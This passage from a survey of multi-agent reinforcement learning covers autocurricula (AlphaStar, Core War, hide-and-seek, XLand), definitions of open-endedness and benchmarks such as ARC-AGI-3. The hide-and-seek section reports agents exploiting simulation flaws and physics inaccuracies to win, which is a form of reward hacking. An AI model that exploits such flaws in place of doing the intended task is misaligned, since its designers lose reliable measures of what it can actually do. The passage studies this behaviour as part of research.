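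Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on a single map to measure what each part of the league contributed. Self-play alone produced an agent rated 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 from mixing self-play with games against past versions. But the self-play agent forgot more about how to beat its past versions. It won an average of 46% of games against its most difficult past version, compared with about 70% for agents that trained against past versions. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

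The full league doesn't seem to have cycled through the same strategies. At each stage of training, the team calculated which mixture of players would be hardest to exploit. The mixture consisted mostly of recent players, whereas cycling would have brought old ones back. The main agents also improved against test opponents that followed particular human strategies and took no part in training. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes a later refinement of the remedy, in which exploiters are much better at spotting weaknesses.

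AlphaStar is weaker evidence that interacting agents invent their own tasks, because it learned many of its strategies from people. Before the league began, its network learned to imitate recorded human games, and during training it received a penalty for straying too far from human play. In the smaller experiments, an agent that used no human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. Vinyals and colleagues explain the difficulty with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Competition discourages it from building aircraft, because it would do worse until it could also use them well, which takes thousands of correct actions.

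Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, describe the same weakness in self-play generally. It rewards only exploration that soon helps an agent win, so agents can get stuck on a mediocre strategy. To address this, they have a language model write each policy as a program. In Car Tag, where a pursuer chases an evader, the model reads the competing programs and the result of a match, then writes a new program for one side. The most successful version keeps a collection of programs. A program that is unlike the others joins the collection, and one that resembles an existing program replaces it only if it plays better. The model could switch from a simple rule to a different method, such as searching ahead, without passing through worse policies. The best programs outplayed strong ones designed by people. However, as with AlphaStar, much of the variety came from human knowledge,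 in this case the text the model had learned from.

### Running out of new strategies

Training in a population can keep agents from cycling through the same strategies without giving them an endless supply of new tasks. If games are shaped like spinning tops, few distinct ways of playing remain at the highest skill levels. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that arms races in two-player, purely competitive games eventually stop producing new experiences.

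In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) saw signs of this in Core War, a game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. Core War programs can express any computation, so the game might seem able to support an endless arms race. In each round, a language model repeatedly altered programs and a selection process kept the best, until one emerged that could fight all the previous winners. The researchers ran this procedure 96 times from different starting programs.

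When each new program faced the winners of up to ten earlier rounds instead of only the latest one, the number of three-way cycles fell by 77%. The programs also became more general within Core War. Programs evolved against one human-written opponent beat or drew with about 28% of human-written programs on average. The share rose over the rounds for programs that faced a changing set of opponents, and one of the best beat or drew with about 85%.

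Meanwhile, programs from separate runs became more alike in how they performed against different opponents, although their code stayed as varied as before. Within each run, behaviour also changed less from round to round. Kumar and colleagues expected some of this slowdown, but not the convergence between runs. Each new winner is a smaller share of the growing pool of opponents, so it changes the task less. Keeping a growing pool to prevent cycling therefore also slows the supply of new tasks. The convergence is weak and shows up only in averages over many runs, and on the measured trend it would take an impractically large number of rounds to complete. Even so, the programs were moving towards one general way of playing, when an endless arms race should have kept producing new ones.

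### The hide-and-seek experiment

The clearest demonstration of an autocurriculum is an OpenAI experiment in which agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2020) placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers among walls, rooms, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. The layout changed between episodes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. They saw only what was in front of them and unobstructed.

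Each episode lasted 240 steps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and nobody received a reward during that period. After that, every hider received +1 at each step when the whole team was out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents were also penalized for straying too far outside the play area, but they received no reward for using the boxes or ramps.

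The agents trained by self-play and went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased hiders, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders built shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers moved ramps up to the shelters and jumped in.
4. About 10 million episodes later, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
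5. After about 380 million episodes in all, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
6. Hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

Each new strategy made the opponents' previous one less useful, as the autocurriculum argument predicts. The hiders also learned to divide the work, often fetching a box each. Teams of three locked 36% more boxes during the preparation phase than a hider working alone.

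The sequence depended on a large amount of training. With the standard settings, agents in one measurement took 132 million episodes, or 34 hours on OpenAI's large training system, to reach the fourth stage. When the team cut the amount of play used for each network update to a quarter of the standard amount or less, agents never reached that stage. The sequence also depended on how the world was designed. When episodes varied less, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes ended up just running away with a box as a shield.

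Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. A quirk in the simulation made the fifth possible by letting agents push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grab it and move with it. Other agents also exploited small inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and some hiders fled the play area behind a shield. In the last two stages, agents did create tasks that nobody had planned, but those tasks came from a flaw that the designers would normally have tried to remove.

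To see whether competition was necessary, the team also trained agents without it and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely seen. The agents moved boxes a lot when the reward depended only on box positions, but much less when it depended on everything they could observe, because they had many other ways to find something new. Researchers using this method had to choose what was worth exploring, whereas in hide-and-seek the boxes mattered because they helped agents win.

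The team then tested whether the skills were useful in other tasks. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes five tests with the same kinds of objects and actions as hide-and-seek. The team trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each test and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had trained by seeking novelty. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both in three tests: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. In a fourth, which required remembering how many boxes had gone behind each wall, they did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents.

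The fifth test was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hiders had built shelters over hundreds of millions of episodes, yet they learned this task slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch and ended at the same level. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills were so entangled that further training couldn't easily pick out the useful one. They think the gains on the other tests came from reusing what the network had learned about perceiving the world, which is easier than reusing a skill. An autocurriculum can therefore produce skills that look general but don't carry over even to a closely related task.

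Baker and colleagues call the strategies available in their environment "inherently bounded" and doubt that agents would get past the sixth stage without changes to it. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) describes the growth of an autocurriculum as unbounded in theory, limited only by the strategies an environment allows and by what the agents can learn. In practice, the environment is a considerable limit. Baker's agents used objects in ways the designers never intended, but they still needed the designers to expand the environment.

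### Building on earlier discoveries

Leibo and colleagues doubt that autocurricula alone would solve the problem problem. An autocurriculum can repeat itself, with agents learning and unlearning the same things. Other animals also compete and cooperate, yet only humans have built up technology over thousands of years, so interaction alone seems insufficient to explain it.

They credit this difference to cultural memory. People copy useful inventions and pass them on, so later generations can improve on them without rediscovering them. A larger population produces more competition and is less likely to lose a skill when one expert dies. New inventions can then support a still larger population. AlphaStar's league has a kind of memory, since it preserves old opponents, but those opponents mainly keep the agents from forgetting how to win. The agents don't build on an old player's inventions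 to make more complicated ones.

Five years later, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, including Leibo, wrote that multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation", meaning innovation that builds on earlier innovation. They found that arms races, crowding and social learning had each achieved only partial success. For instance, agents that imitate experts can learn only what the experts already do, and imitators can crowd out inventors if inventing takes a lot of effort. The team thinks a system combining all these processes would be more likely to succeed, but had not built one.

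*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to testing the role of cultural memory. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin put language-model agents on a grid where they had to find food to survive. The agents could talk, share or steal energy, and have offspring, and each lived for at most 100 steps. They could also leave notes that others could read and revise, and that remained after the writer died. The researchers then used a separate language model to judge from the records which notes had built on earlier ones.

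It found chains of notes that grew more elaborate. In one, records of first meetings led to proposals to cooperate, then to formal rules for sharing energy and a detailed plan that used other agents' maps of where to find food. Some agents also created challenges for their own group. One set of notes ordered everyone to report to one place, and later notes called for independence. A further order threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration, but this exchange had also begun to repeat itself.

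The populations were fragile. Under the standard conditions, they lasted an average of 1,671 out of a possible 3,000 steps, and each agent wrote about five notes. When the instructions encouraged creativity, agents wrote nearly ten notes each but neglected food and reproduction, and their populations died out after about 108 steps. Populations whose agents couldn't read existing notes lasted longest, at about 2,250 steps, but each agent wrote only about three notes, and the agents were more aggressive and less generous.

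These results support the idea that a lasting record helps agents build on one another's work. They are weaker evidence against the 2024 verdict, because each condition had only five runs and a language model judged which notes descended from which. The agents' network also stayed fixed, so later generations had more to read but were no better at learning from it.

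## How open-endedness and generality are defined and measured

Open-endedness is a property of the training process. In hide-and-seek, new strategies seem to have stopped appearing after the sixth stage, but that doesn't show what the finished agents can do. Generality is a property of the trained agent, and it can be measured by fixing the agent's weights after training and testing how many kinds of task it can handle. According to the third premise, open-endedness leads to generality, so testing that premise requires measuring the two separately.

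### A definition based on prediction

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended process by how well somebody watching it can predict what comes next. The process produces a series of things, which they call artifacts. These could be aircraft designs, scientific papers or successive versions of a game-playing policy. An observer sees them one at a time and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) stand for the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The process is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

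- Novelty: for every t and every later artifact T, there is a still later artifact T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: for every artifact T, and any t and t′ with t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A series of artifacts is novel if an observer who stopped learning would eventually find its artifacts harder and harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the series always improves the observer's predictions. Suppose a student who has read a laboratory's first ten papers predicts the twentieth with an error of 3 and the thirtieth with an error of 5. The error is larger for the later paper, as novelty requires. If the student reads nine more papers and the error for the twentieth falls to 1, the predictions have improved, as learnability requires.

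The definition needs both novelty and learnability to rule out random noise. Television static isn't novel, because although an observer can't predict any single dot, they soon learn how often each brightness occurs, and after that later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, unrelated pattern, each switch is a surprise, but the series isn't learnable because the earlier patterns don't help the observer predict the next. Agents that cycle through the same strategies, such as rock, paper and scissors, also fail on novelty, because the observer has seen every strategy after a few rounds.

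Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. In another of their examples, a system designs aircraft. A mouse can't predict the designs and learns nothing from them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them surprising but gets better at predicting them. An alien that knows far more about flight than people do would understand every design and find none surprising. The system is therefore open-ended only for the student. The observer also chooses which features to predict, so the reader of scientific papers can ignore the font.

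Because nobody can watch a process forever, Hughes and colleagues distinguish finite from infinite open-endedness. A finitely open-ended process meets their conditions up to some time limit, and an infinitely open-ended one meets them however long the observer watches. Experiments alone can therefore demonstrate only the finite kind. To measure open-endedness, they suggest asking people how new and learnable the artifacts are, having a language model judge them, or training a program to predict the series of artifacts and recording its errors.

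### AlphaGo, a billion levels and a language model

For AlphaGo, the artifacts are the policies it produced during training, and the observer is an expert human player. The later policies were novel, because they won with moves that professionals would rarely have chosen. They were also learnable, because people improved by studying them. Hughes and colleagues therefore class AlphaGo as open-ended for an expert, but not for an oracle that already knew perfect play, because no policy would be new to it. An average player would learn from the policies at first but eventually be unable to follow them.

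A very large but fixed set of levels, such as a video game with a billion levels, is harder to classify. If the artifacts are levels drawn at random, an observer can eventually learn what sort of level to expect, and novelty ends as it did with the static. But if the artifacts are successive versions of an agent that trains on the levels, new abilities may keep appearing for as long as the agent improves.

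Hughes and colleagues take the second approach with AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned in a successor to XLand with 25 billion possible tasks. Training favoured the tasks from which AdA could learn most. As training went on, AdA could handle a growing range of held-out tasks, which were used only for testing. Novelty began to level off after about a month, so the paper classes AdA as finitely open-ended over that time span. It attributes the levelling off to the limited range of tasks and the limited size of AdA's network.

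The same paper classes the language models of 2024 as not open-ended. Developers usually trained them on a fixed body of text, and an observer who could model that text would eventually stop being surprised. People may still experience a model as open-ended because their memory is limited. The paper compares this to reading Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty. For a long time each article is new and prepares the reader for later ones, but a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule.

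They acknowledge two gaps in this argument. Developers retrain models on new data, and a model's output depends on the text it receives, so it could in principle keep recombining ideas if something outside it checked the results. Both gaps matter more now that developers have added reinforcement learning on a growing supply of tasks and people use models to produce new mathematics that they can check. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced working with Claude, Anthropic's language model. A mathematician could hardly have predicted the proof and can learn from it. One proof isn't an endless series, but knowing that a model began with a fixed body of text is no longer enough to decide whether it is open-ended.

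### Open-ended training can produce a specialist

AlphaGo's training was open-ended for human experts, but it produced only a Go player. Hughes and colleagues call this "narrow superhuman intelligence" and argue that this kind of self-play can't by itself make discoveries that combine ideas from different fields. The narrowness also helped, since the rules of Go kept the search for new strategies manageable and people could appreciate the results because they had invented the game.

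POET, another of their examples, paired each agent in a population with its own terrain. It kept making small changes to the terrains, favouring those that some agents handled much better than others, and occasionally moved agents between terrains. Some agents eventually crossed terrain that no agent could learn to cross by training on it directly, because they had picked up useful skills on other terrains. The series of terrains was open-ended for a human observer, at least until an agent could cross every terrain the program could express. But POET produced a varied collection of specialists, and such a collection can cover many tasks without any of its members being general.

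An open-ended process can also miss large parts of the one task it covers. The definition requires a steady supply of new and learnable policies, but those policies do not have to cover every situation. Hughes and colleagues cite the simple attacks that beat KataGo as an example. A program could keep producing new and learnable Go strategies while remaining weak against attacks that involve rings of stones.

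The language models of 2024 were the reverse case, general in what they could do but, on this definition, not open-ended.

### Scoring an agent across many tasks

The most ambitious measure of generality covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The sum runs over all environments. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can simulate the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment that needs a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a twenty-bit program, about one in a million.

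Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, since the same environment can look simple in one language and complicated in another. Even if both problems were solved, the score would be a poor measure of an agent's failures, because a game as elaborate as Dota 2 would carry so little weight that failing at it completely would hardly lower the total.

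François Chollet, who created the ARC series of tests, argued in 2019 that measuring skill was a mistake, because developers can raise a system's skill by giving it enough practice or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given its prior knowledge and practice. If two agents reach the same standard in a new game, the one that needed less knowledge and practice counts as more intelligent. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, still describes them as measuring the efficiency of skill acquisition. Prior knowledge and practice are hard to measure, because a language model may have read about thousands of games, and a person has a lifetime of experience and whatever evolution supplied.

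Ratings such as Elo are much easier to obtain, since they need only match results. But they cover only one game and one group of players, so a Go rating doesn't measure whether a system can play draughts. If every player in the group improves equally, the ratings stay the same. KataGo's rating also didn't reveal its weakness against rings of stones.

Some tests measure how well agents perform with unfamiliar players. Melting Pot, which Joel Leibo and others at DeepMind released in 2021, separates a game's world and rules, called the substrate, from the players in it. Developers can train agents in the substrate however they like, usually with one another. For the test, the agents enter the same substrate with players they have never met, and the score is the average reward per tested agent. In some tests, the agents are the majority and must deal with a few unfamiliar players, while in others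 they join an established group and must adapt to its conventions.

These held-out co-players show whether an agent has learned only the habits of its training partners. For example, an agent that takes turns smoothly with copies of itself might fail with a co-player that never takes turns. But the world and the rules don't change, so a high score shows only that the agent can play a familiar game with new co-players, not that it could learn a new game.

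### XLand's normalised percentiles

Stooke and colleagues needed a measure that covered a whole task space, meaning every task an environment can express. In XLand, their simulated world of multiplayer games, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on which its goal is satisfied, and an episode lasts 900 steps. An agent whose goal is to stand near a ball can collect almost 900 if the ball is in plain view. If opponents keep taking the ball away, even an excellent player might collect only 100. An average of raw rewards would mostly reflect the games where high rewards are possible, and could hide total failure on a small share of tasks. Judging agents by their worst task would be no better, because one impossible task would give every agent a score of zero.

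The team's measure works as follows:

1. For each goal, take the agent's expected reward, averaged over different worlds, when it faces the known co-players and opposing goals that leave it worst off.
2. Work out the highest reward that the known agents can guarantee under the same conditions, if necessary by choosing at random among several of them. Game theorists call such a mixture a Nash equilibrium.
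3. Divide the agent's reward by that figure to get a normalised score between 0 and 1. If the agent collects 150 and the best known mixture collects 300, the score is 0.5.
4. Put the agent's scores for all the games in order, and read off the percentiles from 0 to 50.

Each agent has 51 scores, one for each percentile of its results from 0 to 50. The score at percentile 0 is its result on its worst game, and the score at percentile 50 is its median result. About four-fifths of its results are at least as good as its score at percentile 20. An agent counts as better than another only if none of its scores is lower than the other's at the same percentile and at least one is higher.

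Suppose agent A scores 1.0 on four of ten games and 0 on the other six, while agent B scores 0.4 on all ten. Both average 0.4, but B scores higher at every percentile from 0 to 50 because the lower half of A's scores are all zero. The table adds two more agents.

| Agent | Scores on ten games | Mean | Percentile 0 | Percentile 25 | Percentile 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 on four, 0 on six | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
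| B | 0.4 on ten | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.0 on six, 0 on four | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.0 on four, 0.4 on six | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

C has a higher mean than B, but neither counts as better, because B scores higher on the weakest games and C scores higher at the median. D is at least as good as B at every game and better at four, yet the measure rates them the same. Stooke and colleagues ignore the upper half of the results so that an agent can't make up for failing at most games by excelling at a few, but this also leaves out real improvements in that half.

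The scores are relative to the best agents known at the time. If a new agent collects 600 in a game where the previous best was 300, an agent that collects 150 drops from 0.5 to 0.25 even though it hasn't changed. A score of 1.0 on every game would show only that no known agent or mixture does better. The whole population might share a blind spot, as every version of KataGo did before somebody trained an adversary, so the measure can't show that a limit on ability has gone. Stooke and colleagues accept this, and describe finding better agents and improving the evaluation as the same problem.

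An agent's percentiles also depend on which games are in the test. A random sample would have missed much of XLand's variety, so the team chose a mixture of simple and complicated games, competitive and cooperative ones, and balanced and unbalanced ones. It combined 1,678 pairings of a world and a game with seven co-players, including one that never moved and one that acted at random, to make 11,746 test tasks. The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, because people could more easily see what skills these required. Any mixture of XLand games would still use the same controls, physics and simple objects, so even perfect scores would not measure an agent's ability to play chess.

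### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It determines each task's length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as task length increases. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For example, a model that completes nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half the two-hour ones and very few that take a day has a time horizon of two hours. The model itself may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

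The time horizon puts very different tasks on one scale, which a rating in a single game can't do. But it measures how long tasks are, not how unfamiliar they are. A model might spend a simulated working day on familiar steps, then fail a five-minute puzzle with strange rules. The figure also applies only to the kind of task METR used, and a model's time horizon could be much longer in programming than in another field. A Go program has no time horizon on these tasks because it can't attempt them, even though a game of Go can take hours.

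### Unfamiliar games in late 2026

Among current tests, ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to measuring whether an agent can handle a game it has never seen. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced it in March as a set of hundreds of turn-based games, all made by human designers, with no instructions or stated goal. A player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

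By September, GPT-6 Astra had beaten the human standard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Excluding people who gave up makes the standard harder to beat. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model worked out the rules of a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded.

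The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and stores its notes. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. With the other one, the provider adapter, the model also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long conversations. Faisal gives the December results for the newer models:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
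|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

An agent that forgets why it tried something has to work out the reason again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. With its reasoning retained, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

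Smaller systems have also done well. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The competition runs on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, and limits entrants' hardware and time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with one graphics card and nine hours. The entry uses an openly available language model that tries a few actions at a time, then writes down which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. The model's weights don't change in response to the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in its notes and the text it is working with.

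These results show that AI systems can now learn many unfamiliar games, which AlphaZero's trained players could not attempt. They don't show which part of the models' training made this possible, or whether other learning agents contributed. Counting actions also doesn't fully measure efficiency in Chollet's sense, because it leaves out everything the model learned beforehand.

The games are also simpler than most real situations. ARC Prize says their goals are fixed and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. They therefore don't test how an agent copes with others that are learning at the same time. Success in them also doesn't guarantee success at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

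Kaggle's Game Arena tests models against one another. In its first chess ranking, according to Chessdom, each pair of models played at least forty games using only text, with no tools and no check that their moves were legal. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the final ranking comes from matches between every pair of models because a short knockout tournament is less reliable. Game Arena later added poker and Werewolf, in which players talk and vote to find the werewolves among them. In January 2026, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* put Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, both now old models, at the top of the Werewolf ranking. People have written about all three games at length, so Game Arena mainly shows which models play well-known games best. Like other ratings, its rankings compare the players in the pool and can't show how those players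 would handle a game nobody had described.

ARC Prize's tests have not stayed difficult for long. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported a top score of 24% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series. A year later the top score was 91.25%. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

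None of these scores alone can show that open-ended training is better than narrow training. To show that, researchers would have to train agents both ways, keep everything else as similar as possible, and test them on the same held-out tasks. Both agents would need observations and actions that let them attempt those tasks.

In a fair comparison, the narrow agent should get as much computation as the whole open-ended process, not just as much as that process's best agent. AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents to obtain three main ones, and the total should include all twelve. It should also include the computation a task generator uses to try out tasks, most of which it discards.

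Network size can also confound comparisons between open-ended and narrow systems. Hughes and colleagues report that AdA could handle a wider range of environments when it had a larger network, and also when it had more training tasks. If an open-ended system has both a larger network and more training tasks than a narrow one, its better score could come from either.

Prior training can have an even larger effect, as AlphaStar's dependence on human games showed. A language model that learns by playing other agents has already been trained on a vast amount of text about games, so researchers need to compare it with the same model before multi-agent training and with a copy given the same amount of some other training.

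The number of tasks is the hardest thing to equalise, because an open-ended process is partly meant to supply more tasks. Researchers could save every task that such a process generates, including copies of the co-players, and train a new agent on the same tasks in random order. If the new agent did equally well, the variety of tasks would explain the result, and generating them in response to the learner's progress would not have mattered. If it did worse, the order or timing must have helped. To find out whether the co-players matter, researchers would also need to train an agent alone on an equally large and varied set of tasks.

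Finally, the agents need the same memory and software during the test. GPT-6 Astra's best scores with its two harnesses differ by 37 percentage points, a gap that could easily hide the effect of a training method or be mistaken for one. If researchers use XLand's percentiles, they also have to measure every agent against the same reference agents, since adding one strong agent can lower the other agents' scores.

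## XLand: agents trained on a very large set of multiplayer games

DeepMind's 2021 XLand experiment is the best-known test of the third premise, that an unending supply of tasks yields general ability. It remains one of the broadest attempts to train game-playing agents from random weights, without any records of human play.

### How XLand builds a task

A task in XLand combines a world, a game and the co-players' policies. The world is the scene at the start of an episode. A program lays out floors at different heights, connects them with ramps, and scatters objects and players over them. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds, then returns it to where it began the episode.

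The game gives each player a goal. The team built goals from four relations: being near something, being on a floor, seeing something and holding something. Relations joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. For example, a player's goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent. At each step the player's reward is

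r = the maximum, over the goal's options, of the minimum over the relations in that option

where a true relation counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The minimum is 1 only if every relation in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option succeeds.

Hide and seek needs only one relation for each player:

- Seeker: see(me, opponent)
- Hider: not see(opponent, me)

The seeker receives a reward of 1 and the hider 0 whenever the seeker can see the hider. Otherwise the rewards are reversed, so the game is fully competitive. If both players' goal is instead to get a yellow pyramid near a yellow sphere, they always receive the same reward, and the game is fully cooperative. Players can see their own goals but not one another's. They can't see their rewards either, so they have to judge from what they see whether they have succeeded.

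Co-players can change what a task requires even when the world and the game stay the same. Suppose two players are each rewarded for holding a purple or a yellow sphere. If the co-player grabs the purple one and runs off, the best plan is to go for the yellow one. If the co-player uses its gadget on anyone it sees, the player may have to stay hidden or strike first.

XLand has 212 relations between particular things, such as the black cube being near the yellow sphere. Stooke and colleagues calculate that goals with three options of three relations each, drawn from about 200, give more than 10³⁷ two-player games. The number is this large because a small set of relations can be combined in many ways. The simulated physics and the controls never change, objects come in four shapes and three colours, each game has at most three players, and every episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

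### How the agents trained

Most tasks drawn at random from XLand would teach an agent little, because they are far too easy or far too hard. The team therefore tried out each candidate task first. The agent played ten episodes, and so did a control policy that acted at random. Stooke and colleagues illustrate the checks with the following thresholds, on a scale where 900 is the highest possible reward:

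1. The agent never collects more than 450, so the task isn't already easy.
2. The agent beats the control by at least 2 in all ten episodes, so the task isn't hopeless.
3. The control averages less than 5, so luck isn't enough.

With these thresholds, an agent would train on a task where it scored between 50 and 300 and random play scored almost nothing. Once the agent could score above 450, it would no longer train on that task.

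Thresholds that help a beginner may hold back a better agent, so the thresholds evolved too. A population of agents trained together, each with its own thresholds, and a program periodically compared pairs of them on a separate set of tasks. It copied the better agent's weights and thresholds over the other's, then altered some of the thresholds at random. In the later stages, it did this only if the better agent did at least as well as the other at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of normalised score and clearly better overall.

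The team trained five such populations, or generations, one after another. Each new generation started with fresh networks, which for their first four billion steps learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. That agent also became a co-player for all later generations. The first generation had only two co-players, one that never moved and one that acted at random.

Agents in the first two generations trained with a reward called self reward-play. It rewarded an agent for reaching its goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again, such as by putting a black cube on the orange floor, taking it off and putting it back. The ordinary reward had discouraged agents from touching things, because an agent that can't see its reward may lose it by moving an object. Self reward-play made them practise changing the world, and the last three generations then trained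 on the ordinary reward. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

### Results in unfamiliar games

The main test used 11,746 tasks whose games and worlds were absent from training. A game didn't count as new if it differed from a training game only in the colours of its objects. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of these tasks. The team found that a person couldn't have done the rest either. Most of them required the agent to make an uncooperative co-player pick something up or stand on a particular floor. In one, a physics fault had put the target out of reach.

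Earning some reward is a low bar, since a single step out of 900 is enough. The normalised scores improved much more between the second generation and the fifth:

| | Second generation | Fifth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

A score can exceed 100% here because a fixed set of older agents set the standard for the test.

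The agent earned some reward in 36 of the 42 hand-made tasks and averaged 585 out of 900 across all 42. The tasks varied greatly in difficulty, and in one the player only had to stay where it started.

In one hand-made world, the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on a high floor with no ramp. The program that generated training worlds never produced this situation. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed leaning against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues caution that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may simply have learned to move things around when nothing else worked.

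Of the six tasks in which the agent earned nothing, three required it to control where a co-player went. In two of these, the co-player was programmed to follow the agent, so the agent only had to lead it to the right floor. The agent needed to experiment with the co-player's behaviour to discover this, and it didn't. In another task, the agent could see a cube but had no direct route to it. The remaining two required the agent to build its way up to a higher floor or across a wide gap. In tasks with such a gap, the agent fell in and couldn't get out. No training world had contained a place where a player could get stuck.

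The agent coped better when the team changed its goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. On 500 simple tasks, it did almost as well after the change as when it had the new goal from the start of an episode.

Further training on single tasks also worked well. The team trained the final agent on each of a selection of the hand-made tasks for 100 million steps, or about half an hour. Its average reward rose from 39% of the maximum to 77%, while agents that started from scratch averaged 9% after the same half hour and earned nothing on most of the tasks. The final agent also learned to lead the co-player that follows it to the right floor. This is strong evidence of transfer, but the final agent had already trained for 200 billion steps, two thousand times as many as the half hour added.

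### Which part of the training did the work

Stooke and colleagues ran several ablations, experiments that remove part of a method to see how much it contributed. After 16 billion steps, which is early in training, agents trained with the full method earned some reward in 84% of held-out tasks. Removing either the task filter or self reward-play made agents do much worse, and with both removed they learned nothing useful.

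For later training, the team measured the score at the 10th percentile. Replacing the evolving population with eight agents that didn't evolve lowered the best agent's score by about 20%. When the team also replaced a part of the network it had designed around XLand's goals, the score fell by about another 30%. Removing only the task filter, so that agents trained on randomly drawn tasks, lowered the score by about 65%.

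The largest gain therefore came from choosing tasks that suited the learner. A program could choose single-player tasks in the same way, so this method doesn't require other agents. None of the ablations removed the co-players. Agents with and without the filter trained alongside the same varied pool, so comparing them doesn't show what the pool contributed.

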